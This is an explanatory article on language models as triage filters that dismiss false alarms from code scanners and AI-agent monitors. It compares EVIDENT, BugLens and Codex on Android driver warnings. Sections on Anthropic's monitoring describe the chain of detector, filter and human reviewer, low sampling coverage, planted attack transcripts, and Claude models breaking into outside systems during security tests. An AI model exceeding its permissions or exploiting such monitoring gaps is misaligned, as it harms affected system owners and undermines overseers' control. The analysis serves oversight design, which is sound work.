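# Using language models as triage filters where missed dangers cost far more than false alarms

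## What a triage filter does and how its mistakes are counted

A triage filter reads alerts from another detector and selects which ones a person will see. A tool that scans source code for flaws may issue thousands of warnings about a large program, most of them about safe code, and a monitor that watches AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by editing files and running commands) can flag thousands of transcripts a week. People don't have time to read them all. Language models can read both code and transcripts, so companies and researchers now use them to remove false alarms before the alerts reach a person.

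A false alarm that gets past the filter takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but a real danger that the filter discards can lead to a break-in, and the person who might have prevented it never learns there was a warning. Researchers disagree about how many missed dangers are acceptable. Some would let a filter discard only what it has ruled out as a danger. Others would accept a few misses to keep the remaining alerts worth reading, or would calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of mistake does. Much of this debate depends on figures that are easy to misread, because a filter can be right in 99 of 100 dismissals and still miss a large share of the dangers.

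### From detector to reviewer

An alert is a detector's report that something may be dangerous. When it arrives, nobody knows whether the danger is real or the alert is a false alarm.

In code scanning, the detector usually uses static analysis, which examines a program's code for errors without running it. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives a typical false alarm from the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of small Java programs for testing such tools. The program receives text that an attacker could have written, stores it in a table under one key, and stores a harmless fixed string under another. It then takes out the harmless string and puts it into a system command. Two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, warn that untrusted input may reach the command. They detect that the attacker's text went into the table and that something came out, but they do not track which key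 each string was stored under.

This alert now goes to the filter, a language model with access to the code. If the model concludes that the attacker's text never leaves the table, it dismisses the alert, and the developer who reviews alerts never sees it. Otherwise it passes the alert to that developer. Dismissing an alert about a real danger is called a wrong dismissal.

Monitoring AI agents involves the same chain with more steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own monitoring in a February 2026 risk report. The detector is a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, that checks a share of the code edits and commands that coding agents produce inside the company. It raises about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discards the common kinds of false alarm and summarizes the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By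 August 2026, the number of cases going to manual review had risen to about 50 a week, according to a commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Why a dismissal claims more than a confirmation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a logical difference between confirming a warning and dismissing it. One execution of the program that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug. Dismissing the warning means asserting that no possible execution triggers the error, and no number of harmless test runs can prove that.

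One example is a real bug in an Android audio driver. The driver has an array of 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15. It takes a number from the user, refuses the request if the number is above 16, and then uses the number as the limit of a loop that writes into the array. Anyone who reads only those lines will think the check makes the loop safe. An earlier language-model filter and manual review both missed the bug.

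They overlooked the number's type. It arrives as a 64-bit integer, which may be negative, and the driver copies it into a 32-bit integer after checking that it is not above 16. The value −4,294,967,279, which is −(2³² − 17), passes the check but becomes 17 when cut down to 32 bits. The loop then runs up to slot 16, which does not exist, and the driver writes outside the array. That one value proves the bug is real. Dismissing the warning amounted to claiming that all 2⁶⁴ values the user could send were safe, and the only support for that claim was a line of code that looked like a guard.

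The asymmetry is weaker for agents, because a transcript records one execution that has already happened, so the filter need not consider every possible input. To dismiss an alert, the filter still has to check that every step in the transcript was harmless, whereas a single plainly harmful command is enough to keep the alert. The transcript may also lack facts needed to judge harm, such as who owned the files that an agent deleted.

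Sometimes a filter can support neither claim, and a careful design allows for this. In EVIDENT, a system built by Li and colleagues, a language model writes a small program that sets up the suspicious code for examination, and a conventional analyzer then checks whether the error can occur there. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the small program passes a set of checks and the analyzer rules the error out. If the analyzer finishes without ruling it out, the warning stays. The warning also stays if the process yields no usable result. This is called abstention, because the filter makes no decision and the reviewer gets the alert. Abstaining never loses a real danger, but it leaves false alarms in the queue, and a filter that always abstained would save reviewers no work.

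### What "sound" means

The word "sound" means something different in program analysis than in logic, and it misleads almost everyone who comes from another field. In logic, a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. In bug finding, a tool is sound if it misses no error of the kind it looks for, as Xie, Naik and colleagues explain in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. By that definition, a tool that put a warning on every line of a program would count as sound, even though it would be useless.

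Even computer scientists use "sound" inconsistently. According to a talk abstract from SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, a sound dynamic analysis, which observes the program while it runs, typically warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis catches all of them. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, defines a sound analysis in his lecture slides as one whose claims are true, as in logic. This definition accounts for both uses, since a tool that reports bugs is sound if it raises no false alarms, and a tool that certifies code as free of a certain kind of bug is sound if it misses none of that kind.

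Dismissing an alert amounts to claiming that it is harmless. So a triage filter is sound if it never dismisses a real danger, even if it passes on many false alarms.

Full soundness is rare even in conventional tools. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately made some unsound choices. JavaScript, for instance, has a function called eval that runs a piece of text as program code. An analysis could assume that eval might do anything, but its results would become too vague to use, so analyses commonly assume that eval does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. The paper calls an analysis "soundy" if it is sound except for named language features that it deliberately does not model.

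These exceptions matter a good deal for one common kind of dismissal. When a company learns that a library in its product contains a vulnerable function, the vulnerability may do no harm if the product never runs that function. The company therefore checks reachability, which means whether any execution of the program can get to the function. The usual method is to build a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and look for a path. But a Java program can also use reflection, which lets it choose a function by name while it runs. Livshits and colleagues list reflection among the features that analyses commonly ignore, and warn that ignoring it can make much of a codebase invisible to the analysis. The call graph may then lack a path to the vulnerable function that exists in the program.

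### A thousand alerts

Most filters are not sound, so their mistakes need counting. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real dangers and 950 are false alarms. The base rate, the share of incoming alerts that are real dangers, is 5%.

The filter's recall is the share of real dangers it keeps, here 90%, so its miss rate is 10%. Its removal rate is the share of false alarms it dismisses, here 94%. Of the 50 real dangers, it keeps 45 and misses 5. Of the 950 false alarms, it dismisses 893 and keeps 57. The reviewer therefore gets 102 alerts instead of 1,000. The filter's precision is the share of those 102 alerts that are real, here 44%.

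This filter dismissed five real alerts, a tenth of the total, but it is good by most standards. It cut the reading by nine tenths and raised the share of real alerts in the queue from one in twenty to nearly one in two. Of its 898 dismissals, 893 (99.4%) were correct.

The 99.4% and the 10% both come from the same five mistakes, counted first against the 898 dismissals and then against the 50 dangers. When real dangers are rare, nearly every dismissal is right whatever the filter does. A filter that dismissed alerts at random would be right in 95% of its dismissals here. For the same reason, checking a few dismissals by hand can make the filter look safer than it is. An audit sample is a set of dismissed alerts that someone picks for a full check, in order to estimate how many dismissals were wrong. A random audit sample of 100 from these 898 would have a 55% chance of containing none of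 the five mistakes.

The next table shows the same filter at work on two streams of alerts.

| | 50 real dangers in 1,000 alerts | 500 real dangers in 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers kept | 45 | 450 |
| Real dangers dismissed | 5 | 50 |
| False alarms kept | 57 | 30 |
| False alarms dismissed | 893 | 470 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Removal rate | 94% | 94% |
| Precision | 44% | 94% |
| Share of dismissals that are right | 99.4% | 90.4% |
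| Accuracy | 93.8% | 92% |
| Accuracy of dismissing everything | 95% | 50% |

The base rate does not affect recall or removal rate, because each is calculated from only one kind of alert, but it does affect all the other measures. With b for the base rate, r for recall and m for the removal rate, precision is rb / (rb + (1 − m)(1 − b)), and the share of dismissals that are wrong is (1 − r)b / ((1 − r)b + m(1 − b)). About half of the test programs in the OWASP Benchmark (1,415 of 2,740) contain a real vulnerability. A filter with high precision on that benchmark may still give a developer mostly false alarms in a codebase where one warning in twenty is real.

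Accuracy, the share of all alerts that the filter handles correctly, is the worst of these measures. The example filter scores 93.8%, while a script that dismissed all 1,000 alerts unread would score 95%. Compared with that script, the filter gets one more alert right for every real danger it keeps and one more wrong for every false alarm it keeps, so it is more accurate only if its precision is above one half.

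This happens in published results too. Li and colleagues tested filters on 200 Android warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. Using GPT-5.5, EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the bugs, for an accuracy of 71%. Filters that left the final decision to the language model scored 2.0 to 5.5 points higher, but each dismissed between 11 and 18 of the bugs. Dismissing all 200 warnings would have scored 80%, higher than any of the filters. Accuracy counts a missed vulnerability and a few minutes spent reading a false alarm as equal errors, and hardly anyone who runs a filter would consider them equally bad.

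Precision can also mislead, because some papers treat the false alarm as the thing to be found and use "precision" to mean the share of dismissals that are right. In that usage the example filter has a precision of 99.4%, compared with 44% in the ordinary usage. Xiong and Zhang count this way. Their best configuration, on warnings from C and C++ projects, identified 95.5% of the false alarms with 95.5% precision. These figures imply that the filter wrongly dismissed about 4.5 real vulnerabilities for every 100 false alarms in the stream. The share of real vulnerabilities lost depends on how common they were. The filter would have lost 4.5% of them if they were as common as false alarms, and 45% if there were ten false alarms for each real vulnerability.

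### Recall along a chain

A danger reaches a decision only if every stage lets it through. Suppose a program contains 80 real dangers. The detector reports 50 of them, the filter keeps 45 of those, and the reviewer recognizes 36 of the 45. The stages have recalls of 62.5%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 45%, or 36 out of 80. A chain's recall is the product of its stages' recalls, as long as each later stage is measured only on the dangers that the previous stage let through.

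Multiplying the catch rates of two chained stages gives the correct combined rate only if their misses are independent. Suppose each stage catches 90 of the same 100 dangers when tested separately. Multiplying their rates predicts that the chain will catch 81, but it will catch 90 if both stages miss the same ten dangers and 80 if they miss entirely different ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives enough figures to calculate the recall of a filter inside a working chain, which is rare. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its actions in place of the user. A quick first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged and can overrule the block. In triage terms, the first stage is the detector and the second is the filter, but here any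 action the filter dismisses as safe runs without human review.

On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. Recall therefore fell from 93.4% to 83%, which means the second stage caught about 89% of the cases that reached it. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the system, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, so the second stage caught about 96% of the attempts that reached it. In return, the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions that auto mode blocked by mistake from 8.5% to 0.4%, removing about 95% of these false alarms. This filter is very similar to the invented one in the thousand-alert example. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions out of 52, and a standard confidence interval runs from 9% to 30%.

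Even though the recalls of the two stages multiply, adding a filter can also increase the share of dangers found, because it allows a more sensitive detector. Anthropic could use a first stage that blocks 8.5% of harmless actions only because a second stage removes false alarms. Without a filter, a team may have to make its detector less sensitive until people can tolerate the number of false alarms. A detector that catches 95% of dangers, followed by a filter with 90% recall, finds 85.5% of them, far more than a less sensitive detector that catches 60% and has no filter. The fair comparison for a filter is therefore with what the team would do without it, which is seldom to read everything.

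The last stage is a person, who can also miss dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands while they worked on a coding task. At one point the experimenters swapped in the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were clicking through a long run of mostly harmless requests, so their refusal rate should not be used as an estimate for a specialist who reads 20 selected transcripts a week. But the study is a good reason not to assume that the human stage has 100% recall.

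For agent monitoring, the share of real dangers caught overall can't be calculated, because the recall of the middle stage is missing. In the February report, Anthropic said its detector had a recall of 91% on 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, but that it had not evaluated the filter that follows. If that filter keeps 89% of real dangers, as the second stage of auto mode did, the two stages together find 81%, and if it keeps half, they find 46%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, makes the same criticism, that outsiders can learn how often a monitor flags a planted attack but not how often the attack survives the later filters and reaches a person. GovAI asks companies to publish how often that happens.

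### Alerts that a filter silences and alerts that nobody raised

A danger can be missed in two ways, and published figures do not always distinguish between them. The Android bug was missed in one of these ways, when a language model and human review dismissed a detector's report of it. That report still recorded what the detector had found and where.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of Claude models breaking into real systems outside the company during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and reported three in July. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had never covered. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. No filter had made a mistake about the fourth case, because there had been no alert to dismiss.

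Anthropic then searched again, far more widely. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly dismissed a fifth, a second check of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts could still find it. But an incident that the first scan missed would be among some 472 million unflagged transcripts, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

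A filter's recall measures only the first of these losses. Even if a filter keeps every real danger it receives, the chain can still miss most dangers if the detector examines little of the traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors sampled 0.2% of one broad class of internal traffic, in which models use tools outside the common agent setups. About 499 of every 500 items in that class therefore had no chance of raising an alert.

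## The case for dismissing an alert only when the danger is ruled out

The strictest policy for a triage filter is to dismiss an alert only after ruling the danger out, and to pass everything else to a person. Even this policy can't catch dangers that the detector never reported. Li and colleagues, who built EVIDENT, argue for this policy for warnings about code. They agree that language models are good at finding the parts of a program that matter to a warning, but they object to letting the model give the verdict, because a plausible account of why an error should not happen is no evidence that it can't. In EVIDENT, the model therefore only prepares the material for a proof.

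### What goes wrong when the model decides

Three of the same researchers had earlier built BugLens, a filter that let the model make the final decision. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how BugLens takes a language model through the steps of a conventional analysis. The model works out when the program reaches the suspect operation, collects the checks on the untrusted value along the way, describes what each check does to the value's range, and decides whether the error can still occur. The researchers ran BugLens on 251 warnings from Suture, a static analyzer for Linux drivers. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it kept all 24 real bugs and dismissed 218 of the 227 false alarms. People had dismissed four of the 24 real bugs in an earlier manual review.

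This result depended heavily on the model, so it doesn't show that a proof is unnecessary. On 120 warnings about sound drivers, 22 of them real bugs, the same procedure wrongly dismissed no bugs with o3-mini, one with GPT-4.1, 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even o3-mini wrongly dismissed bugs in single runs, but BugLens asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, which kept those mistakes out of the final result.

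A common cause was that the models stopped analyzing the code once they had found a safety check, since code that checks its input is usually safe. The BugLens paper, by Li and colleagues, gives the example of a function that caps a number at the size of an array, but only when a configuration flag is on. With the flag off, the number passes through unchanged, so a model that overlooks the flag will wrongly call the code safe.

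In 2022, Linux gained a central check on the values that users send to audio controls. In some runs of the EVIDENT experiments on an older Android kernel that lacked this check, the model reasoned as if it were there and concluded that the driver received only safe values. On other warnings, the model reached opposite verdicts from one run to the next.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a better model or a fuller prompt might avoid any one of these errors. They object that nobody can tell from a verdict whether the model did the work to justify a dismissal or just guessed correctly. An agent can look up any code, but nothing forces it to look up the one definition that settles the case, or to use that definition once it has it.

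### Ruling out an error for every input

The alternative is abstract interpretation, which analyzes a program for all its inputs at once. It replaces the exact values a variable can take with a simpler description that is certain to include them all. A common choice is an interval, which records only the smallest and largest possible values.

Suppose a program reads a number n between 0 and 255, rejects it if it is above 49, and otherwise writes to slot n of an array whose slots run from 0 to 49. The analysis starts with the interval [0, 255] for n and narrows it to [0, 49] after the check. Every number in that interval is a valid slot, so the analysis has ruled out a write outside the array for all 256 inputs without running the program.

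Suppose the program also computes m = 49 − n and writes to slot n + m. The sum is always 49, so this write is safe too. But m has the interval [0, 49], and adding the two intervals gives [0, 98]. Intervals don't record that m shrinks as n grows, so the analysis warns about slots 50 to 98, which the program can never write to.

Both results arise because, as Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, the analysis covers a superset of the program's real executions. If nothing in the superset reaches an error, no real execution does either. If something does, that execution may exist only in the simplified description of the program. Testing covers a subset of the real executions, so it can miss errors but doesn't raise false alarms. Cousot adds that no automatic analyzer of this kind can avoid false alarms on every program. More detailed descriptions remove some of them but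 take more computation.

That makes abstract interpretation well suited to the strict policy, because a dismissal requires that the analyzer give no warning. EVIDENT uses Eva, the value analysis in Frama-C, a set of tools for C programs. The official manual, *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the rule with division. Eva leaves out a warning about division by zero only if the set of values it has computed for the divisor excludes zero.

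For some software, engineers can run such an analyzer on the whole program. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues designed one called ASTRÉE for safety-critical control programs and report that it produces very few false alarms on them. An operating-system driver is much harder to analyze. An analysis that began where the driver starts up would have to follow a vast number of kernel states before it reached the suspect line. The analyzer can't simply begin at that line either, because the code there depends on objects that the rest of the kernel has set up. EVIDENT uses the language model to supply that missing context.

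### From a warning to a proof

The Android audio-driver bug shows how EVIDENT works. The driver rejects numbers above 16, but it checks the 64-bit original and then uses a 32-bit copy as its loop limit. A large negative number can therefore pass the check and become 17 when copied.

The driver originally copied the number and then checked the copy, so it would have blocked this attack, because 17 is above 16. Pandey's *asoc*, a patch meant to prevent access outside an array, moved the check ahead of the copy so that the driver would no longer store a number that failed the check. This produced the misleading check, which looked at the 64-bit original and let negative numbers through. Ahire's *asoc*, a later patch to the same function, added the missing test for numbers below zero. A reviewer who looked at the history before that second patch would have found a recent fix for exactly the kind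 of error in the warning, which was a persuasive but wrong reason to dismiss it.

EVIDENT starts from the detector's warning, which identifies where the untrusted value enters, which line may go wrong, and what would count as an error there, in this case a slot number beyond the end of the array. The warning also gives two paths. One follows the value from the user's data to the loop limit, then to the slot number and the write. The other follows the function calls from a user program's system call, through the kernel's audio framework, to the driver.

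The model then writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the suspect code and calls it. The harness can start anywhere along the path of function calls. Starting near the user's system call runs more of the real framework but requires setting up more kernel state. Starting at the driver function requires less setup, but the harness must build the objects that the framework would have passed in. The model can look up definitions, callers and types with a code-navigation tool as it works. The simplified harness that Li and colleagues print for the audio bug starts at the driver function, creates the three objects it needs, links them and makes the call.

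The most important restriction is that the model marks which input values an attacker could influence but does not choose their range. The compiler finds each marked value's type, and Eva analyzes every value that type allows. The number from the user is a 64-bit integer, so Eva covers the full 64-bit range. Without this rule, the model could repeat the reviewers' mistake by reading the check, concluding that the number lies between 0 and 16, and writing that range into the harness. Eva would then correctly prove that no number from 0 to 16 causes an error, but it would never analyze the negative numbers.

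Before Eva gives a verdict, EVIDENT checks the harness in three ways. It looks for inputs that the model has fixed or narrowed, including other values, such as global settings, that could affect whether the error occurs. It runs a quick analysis to see whether the harness reaches the suspect line. It also confirms that the harness passes through points along the value's reported path, such as the copy into the 32-bit integer, because a program can reach the right line without using the dangerous value.

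Some suspect lines are unreachable, for example because a feature is switched off in that build, but a badly built harness can also fail to reach a line. EVIDENT therefore accepts that a line is unreachable only if the harness reaches an earlier point on the path and Eva reports no error before the line. When a harness fails a check, EVIDENT returns the details to the model, which can try again until it runs out of attempts.

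For the audio driver, Eva starts with the full 64-bit range. The check removes everything above 16, which leaves −2⁶³ to 16. Copying into a 32-bit integer keeps only the last 32 bits, and the remaining range includes every combination of those bits. The loop limit could therefore be any 32-bit integer, up to 2,147,483,647. A limit of 17 is enough to write outside the array, so Eva can't rule out the error.

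EVIDENT dismisses a warning only when Eva returns "no bug". A warning that ends as "still alarmed" goes to a person. If EVIDENT never gets a usable result from an accepted harness, it marks the warning "unresolved", which also keeps it in the queue. The model's explanations, a timeout or a harness that merely passes the checks don't count as evidence.

### How many bugs each filter lost

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 Android warnings from two detectors, 126 from Suture and 74 from one built on CodeQL. They published the paper in June 2026 and changed some of the counts in an October revision. In the revision, where each result is the majority of three runs, EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 dismissed 102 false alarms without losing any of the 40 bugs. In the June version, it dismissed 111, also without losing any bugs.

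They compared this with filters in which the model decides. BugLens, now running on GPT-5.5, missed 14 of the 40 bugs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 18, even though it could search the entire kernel source and used its highest reasoning setting. It still missed 11 when instructed to avoid misses. Both BugLens and Codex recognized the audio-driver bug, so the newer model had overcome the failure that motivated the project. Many of their misses still followed the old pattern, in which the model relies on a check that is incomplete or applies only under some conditions.

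The slightly higher accuracy of these filters implies that they dismissed between 117 and 131 false alarms, compared with 102. For each bug they lost, they removed between one and two extra false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a bug is hardly worse than reading a couple of warnings.

The June version gives a fuller breakdown for the 126 Suture warnings, which included 39 of the 40 bugs.

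| Filter and model | Bugs dismissed (of 39) | False alarms dismissed (of 87) | Unresolved warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 55 | 7 |
| EVIDENT, GLM-5.1 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| EVIDENT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 47 | 18 |
| EVIDENT, GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 41 |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 14 | 58 | 0 |
| BugLens, o3-mini | 17 | 64 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 18 | 55 | 0 |

On these warnings, Codex removed the same number of false alarms as EVIDENT did with the same model, but it lost 18 bugs. When EVIDENT uses a weaker model, more of its harnesses fail and more warnings stay unresolved. The weaker model did not cause wrong dismissals here, whereas changing the model in BugLens raised the number of lost bugs from none to 13. A company using EVIDENT could therefore start with a cheap model and send only the unresolved warnings to a better one.

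That safety depends on how a team handles unresolved warnings. With GPT-5.4 mini, 12 of the 39 bugs ended up among them, so a team that treated unresolved warnings as probably fine would miss nearly a third of the bugs.

The comparison puts BugLens at somewhat of a disadvantage. With o3-mini, BugLens lost no bugs in its own test and 17 in this one, partly because the later study counts bugs differently. BugLens was built to find errors with a security impact. The EVIDENT comparison removed the component that judges impact and counted any error the program can reach, even one an attacker probably couldn't exploit. Under this broader definition, the number of real bugs among the Suture warnings rose from 24 to 39. A team that cares only about exploitable flaws might not mind missing some of the 17 lost bugs.

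### Proofs about the wrong program

A formal analyzer alone does not prevent wrong dismissals. Li and colleagues showed this by removing parts of EVIDENT while leaving the verdict to its analyzer, Eva. In the October version of the experiment, when the model chose the input ranges and its harnesses went unchecked, the system wrongly dismissed nine bugs. With full-range inputs but no checks, it wrongly dismissed one. The complete system wrongly dismissed none. In the cases that were wrongly dismissed, Eva correctly analyzed harnesses in which the bug could not occur, but its conclusion did not hold for the driver.

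In the June version, the same three setups had wrongly dismissed 7, 6 and no bugs. The complete system did best in both versions. In the June figures, the checks prevented almost all the wrong dismissals, but in the October figures, full-range inputs prevented most of them and the checks caught just one more. Because there were so few bugs and the model writes a different harness each time, the experiment can't show how much protection the checks provide.

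The researchers also tried restricting the model with fixed rules for where to start and how to connect the objects. In June, this version lost no bugs either, but it left 80 of the 126 warnings unresolved because the rules could not rebuild enough of the kernel's state to reach the suspect code. EVIDENT would not be useful without the model's judgment about context, so that judgment remains a possible source of error.

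A proof about the harness holds for the driver only if every way of triggering the error in the driver has a counterpart in the harness. A harness that fails any of the checks is unfit, but one that passes them all may still leave out a way of triggering the error. Proving that it leaves none out would take the whole-program analysis that the harness is meant to avoid.

The Eva manual gives an example of how this goes wrong. A program has two setup functions. The first sets a flag if it succeeds, and the second does its work only if the flag is set. If someone analyzes the second function as though the program began there, the flag still has its initial value of zero. Eva then treats the work as unreachable code, skips it, and misses every error in it. EVIDENT's check on global values is meant to catch such cases, but it can't remove other limits the manual lists. For example, Eva does not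 account for interrupts, and it does not check the descriptions it is given of library functions whose code is missing.

EVIDENT adds its own assumptions. It uses handwritten, simplified stand-ins for parts of the kernel, including memory allocation, which the real code handles in ways that Eva can't follow. If a stand-in leaves out something the real function does, a proof can depend on the omission. EVIDENT also doesn't model concurrent operations, so a dismissal rules out the error only when no other operation interferes. This is a serious gap in a kernel, where many operations run at once.

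Li and colleagues do not claim full soundness. They argue that the remaining assumptions exist as code, which an engineer can read, test and correct. All the warnings share the same stand-ins, about 600 lines in total, so an engineer could realistically review them once, but reading every harness would take more time than the filter saves. In practice, EVIDENT is closer to a soundy analysis than to a sound one, though what it leaves out depends partly on what a model wrote for each warning. This is still better than relying on a model's explanation, because an engineer who doubts a dismissal can open the harness and see which values the analysis covered.

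### Forty bugs from a narrow source

EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs, which is a good result from a small sample. If its true miss rate were 7%, it would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 40, so the test can't exclude a rate that high. Even 7% is far below the 28% to 45% that the other filters lost on the same warnings, and chance does not explain the difference. But the result doesn't show that the miss rate is zero, as people tend to assume when a method involves proofs.

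The bugs are also more alike than a random sample would be. Suture reported 39 of them, all in drivers for sound or for a hardware connection called I²C. Drivers of the same kind share a framework, so a harness method that works for one is likely to work for another. The CodeQL-based detector contributed 74 warnings and one bug. EVIDENT kept that bug, but a single case is almost no evidence of how often it would lose others from the same detector.

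The researchers also debugged the checks on these same 200 warnings, using a different language model. This doesn't mean that they tuned EVIDENT to the answers, but they had a chance to fix harness problems that appeared during debugging and would have missed any that appear only in other code. A fresh set of drivers would be a much better test, but the paper doesn't include one.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. They come from earlier papers and further manual review, and manual review had previously dismissed four of the 24 real bugs from Suture. If a warning labeled a false alarm is really a bug, a filter that dismisses it is scored as correct. This weakens the claim of zero misses more than the comparison with other filters, because the same doubt applies to them. The four dismissed bugs also weaken the case for returning to human judgment in response to EVIDENT's weaknesses.

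### What stays in the queue

The clearest drawback of the strict policy is that it keeps some false alarms. EVIDENT kept 58 of 160 in the October test. The June version, which kept 49, gives the reasons. In 16 cases, Eva lacked a relation between values in different parts of the program, such as a pointer and the length of the data it points to. This is the n + m problem on a larger scale. In another 12, the harness described a kernel object too vaguely, so Eva found errors that could happen only with objects the real kernel never creates. The other 21 gave no usable result, most often because the code contained patterns that the tools don't support.

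Better kernel stand-ins would remove some of these alerts, and the researchers expect to improve them, but it is uncertain how far that can go. Each relation that Eva lacks may be specific to one driver, and someone would have to write it down and verify it. A false relation can cause a real bug to be dismissed when it would otherwise have been kept.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Each warning took about ten minutes to process, mostly in Eva, and cost about $0.50 in model use, less than half the cost of Codex. A thousand warnings would take roughly a week on one machine, but a company could divide them among many machines because they don't depend on each other. Ten minutes of machine time is easy to justify if it saves a reviewer a few minutes, but it would be too slow for a filter that has to answer while an agent waits to run its next command.

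The policy also works only if an analyzer can recognize the error. EVIDENT handles memory and integer errors, for which a short formula can describe exactly what would go wrong at the suspect line, but it doesn't judge whether an attacker could exploit them. Many alerts have no such formula. For example, whether an agent had permission to delete a file depends on facts about people and their instructions, so checking a range of values can't settle it. A filter that required proof before dismissing such alerts would have to keep nearly all of them.

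Even where the policy suits the task, it can leave people with a lot to read. In the Android test, the queue shrank from 200 warnings to 98, of which 40 were real, and few reviewers would object to that. But one in five of the original warnings was real. If only one in twenty were, and EVIDENT removed the same share of false alarms, 1,000 warnings would leave a queue of about 394, containing all 50 bugs and 344 false alarms. A reviewer who had time for 100 and couldn't tell which to read first would find about 13 of the bugs.

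## The case for accepting some misses to keep alerts worth reading

The case for a looser filter starts from the bugs that a reviewer never reads. In that example, EVIDENT kept all 50 bugs, but the reviewer still missed 37 because they were in the unread part of the queue.

In the Android test, the most careful filter that let the language model decide lost 11 of 40 bugs, and the most aggressive removed 131 of 160 false alarms. A hypothetical filter that matched both results would be better than any in the test. It would pass on about 208 of the same 1,000 warnings, 36 of them real. A reviewer with time to read 100 warnings would find about 17 bugs with this filter, compared with 13 using EVIDENT. A reviewer with time for 200 would find 35 instead of 25. EVIDENT finds more bugs only if the reviewer can read more than about 290 warnings, because the hypothetical filter dismisses 14 bugs that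 the reviewer never sees.

This comparison assumes that people read the hundredth warning as carefully as the first, but companies that have given scanners to thousands of programmers report that the programmers read later warnings less carefully.

### When programmers stop believing the tool

Xie and colleagues argued in 2005 that whether soundness is good or bad depends on the application, because a bug-finding tool must trade off missed bugs against computing time and its users' time. A sound tool misses no bugs, but it usually takes more of both. They noted that engineers sometimes switch off part of a sound tool's analysis to get fewer false alarms.

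Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe this tradeoff in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. They had turned a research tool into Coverity, a commercial bug finder that about 700 customers had licensed by the end of 2009. When more than about 30% of the warnings were false, people ignored the tool. Users who had lost trust in it also began to label complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed to keep false alarms below 20% of warnings, and it usually chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. For many years it gave up on checks for concurrency errors, which it could find but couldn't explain to many users.

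If this account is right, false alarms waste time and, in large enough numbers, will lead people to dismiss real warnings. That does the same harm as a filter with poor recall.

Google has set numerical limits on false alarms from the tools that check its code. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), a check that can stop code from compiling must raise no false alarms. A check that comments during code review, when colleagues read a change before accepting it, may be wrong up to 10% of the time. If too many reviewers click "Not useful" on its comments, the team switches the check off until its author improves it. Sadowski and colleagues admit in a footnote that the first author chose 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers. Sonar, which sells the scanner SonarQube, reported that 3.2% of the issues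 its users reviewed in 2025 were false alarms.

These percentages are shares of the warnings that people see, so they equal one minus precision. They also depend on developers' opinions, because Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer did nothing about it, even if the fault was real. One of its checks flagged calls to a text-formatting function that had too many arguments. About once a week a developer complained that the check was wrong, and each time it was right. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the warning. Other true warnings are unimportant. In 2009, Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from an older tool and filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%.

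The limits are hard to meet when real dangers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 alerts are real and a filter keeps all 50, it can let through only 12 of the 950 false alarms to stay below Coverity's 20% limit, and only five to stay below Google's 10%. It would have to remove about 99% of the false alarms. EVIDENT removed 64%, which would leave a queue that is 87% false alarms, and the most aggressive filter in the Android test removed 82%. A team that applied the limits strictly would have to miss many real dangers or use a less noisy detector.

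### What else decides whether people act

False alarms are only part of the reason people ignore alerts. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the company first ran its analyzer, Infer, on its Android code every night and assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to developers. The team thought fewer than 20% were false, but developers fixed almost none of them. When warnings from the same analysis appeared as comments during code review, developers fixed over 70%. They explained that a warning about something else interrupted their current work and might not concern their own code. A team whose alerts go unread could therefore try showing them at a better time before letting a filter discard any.

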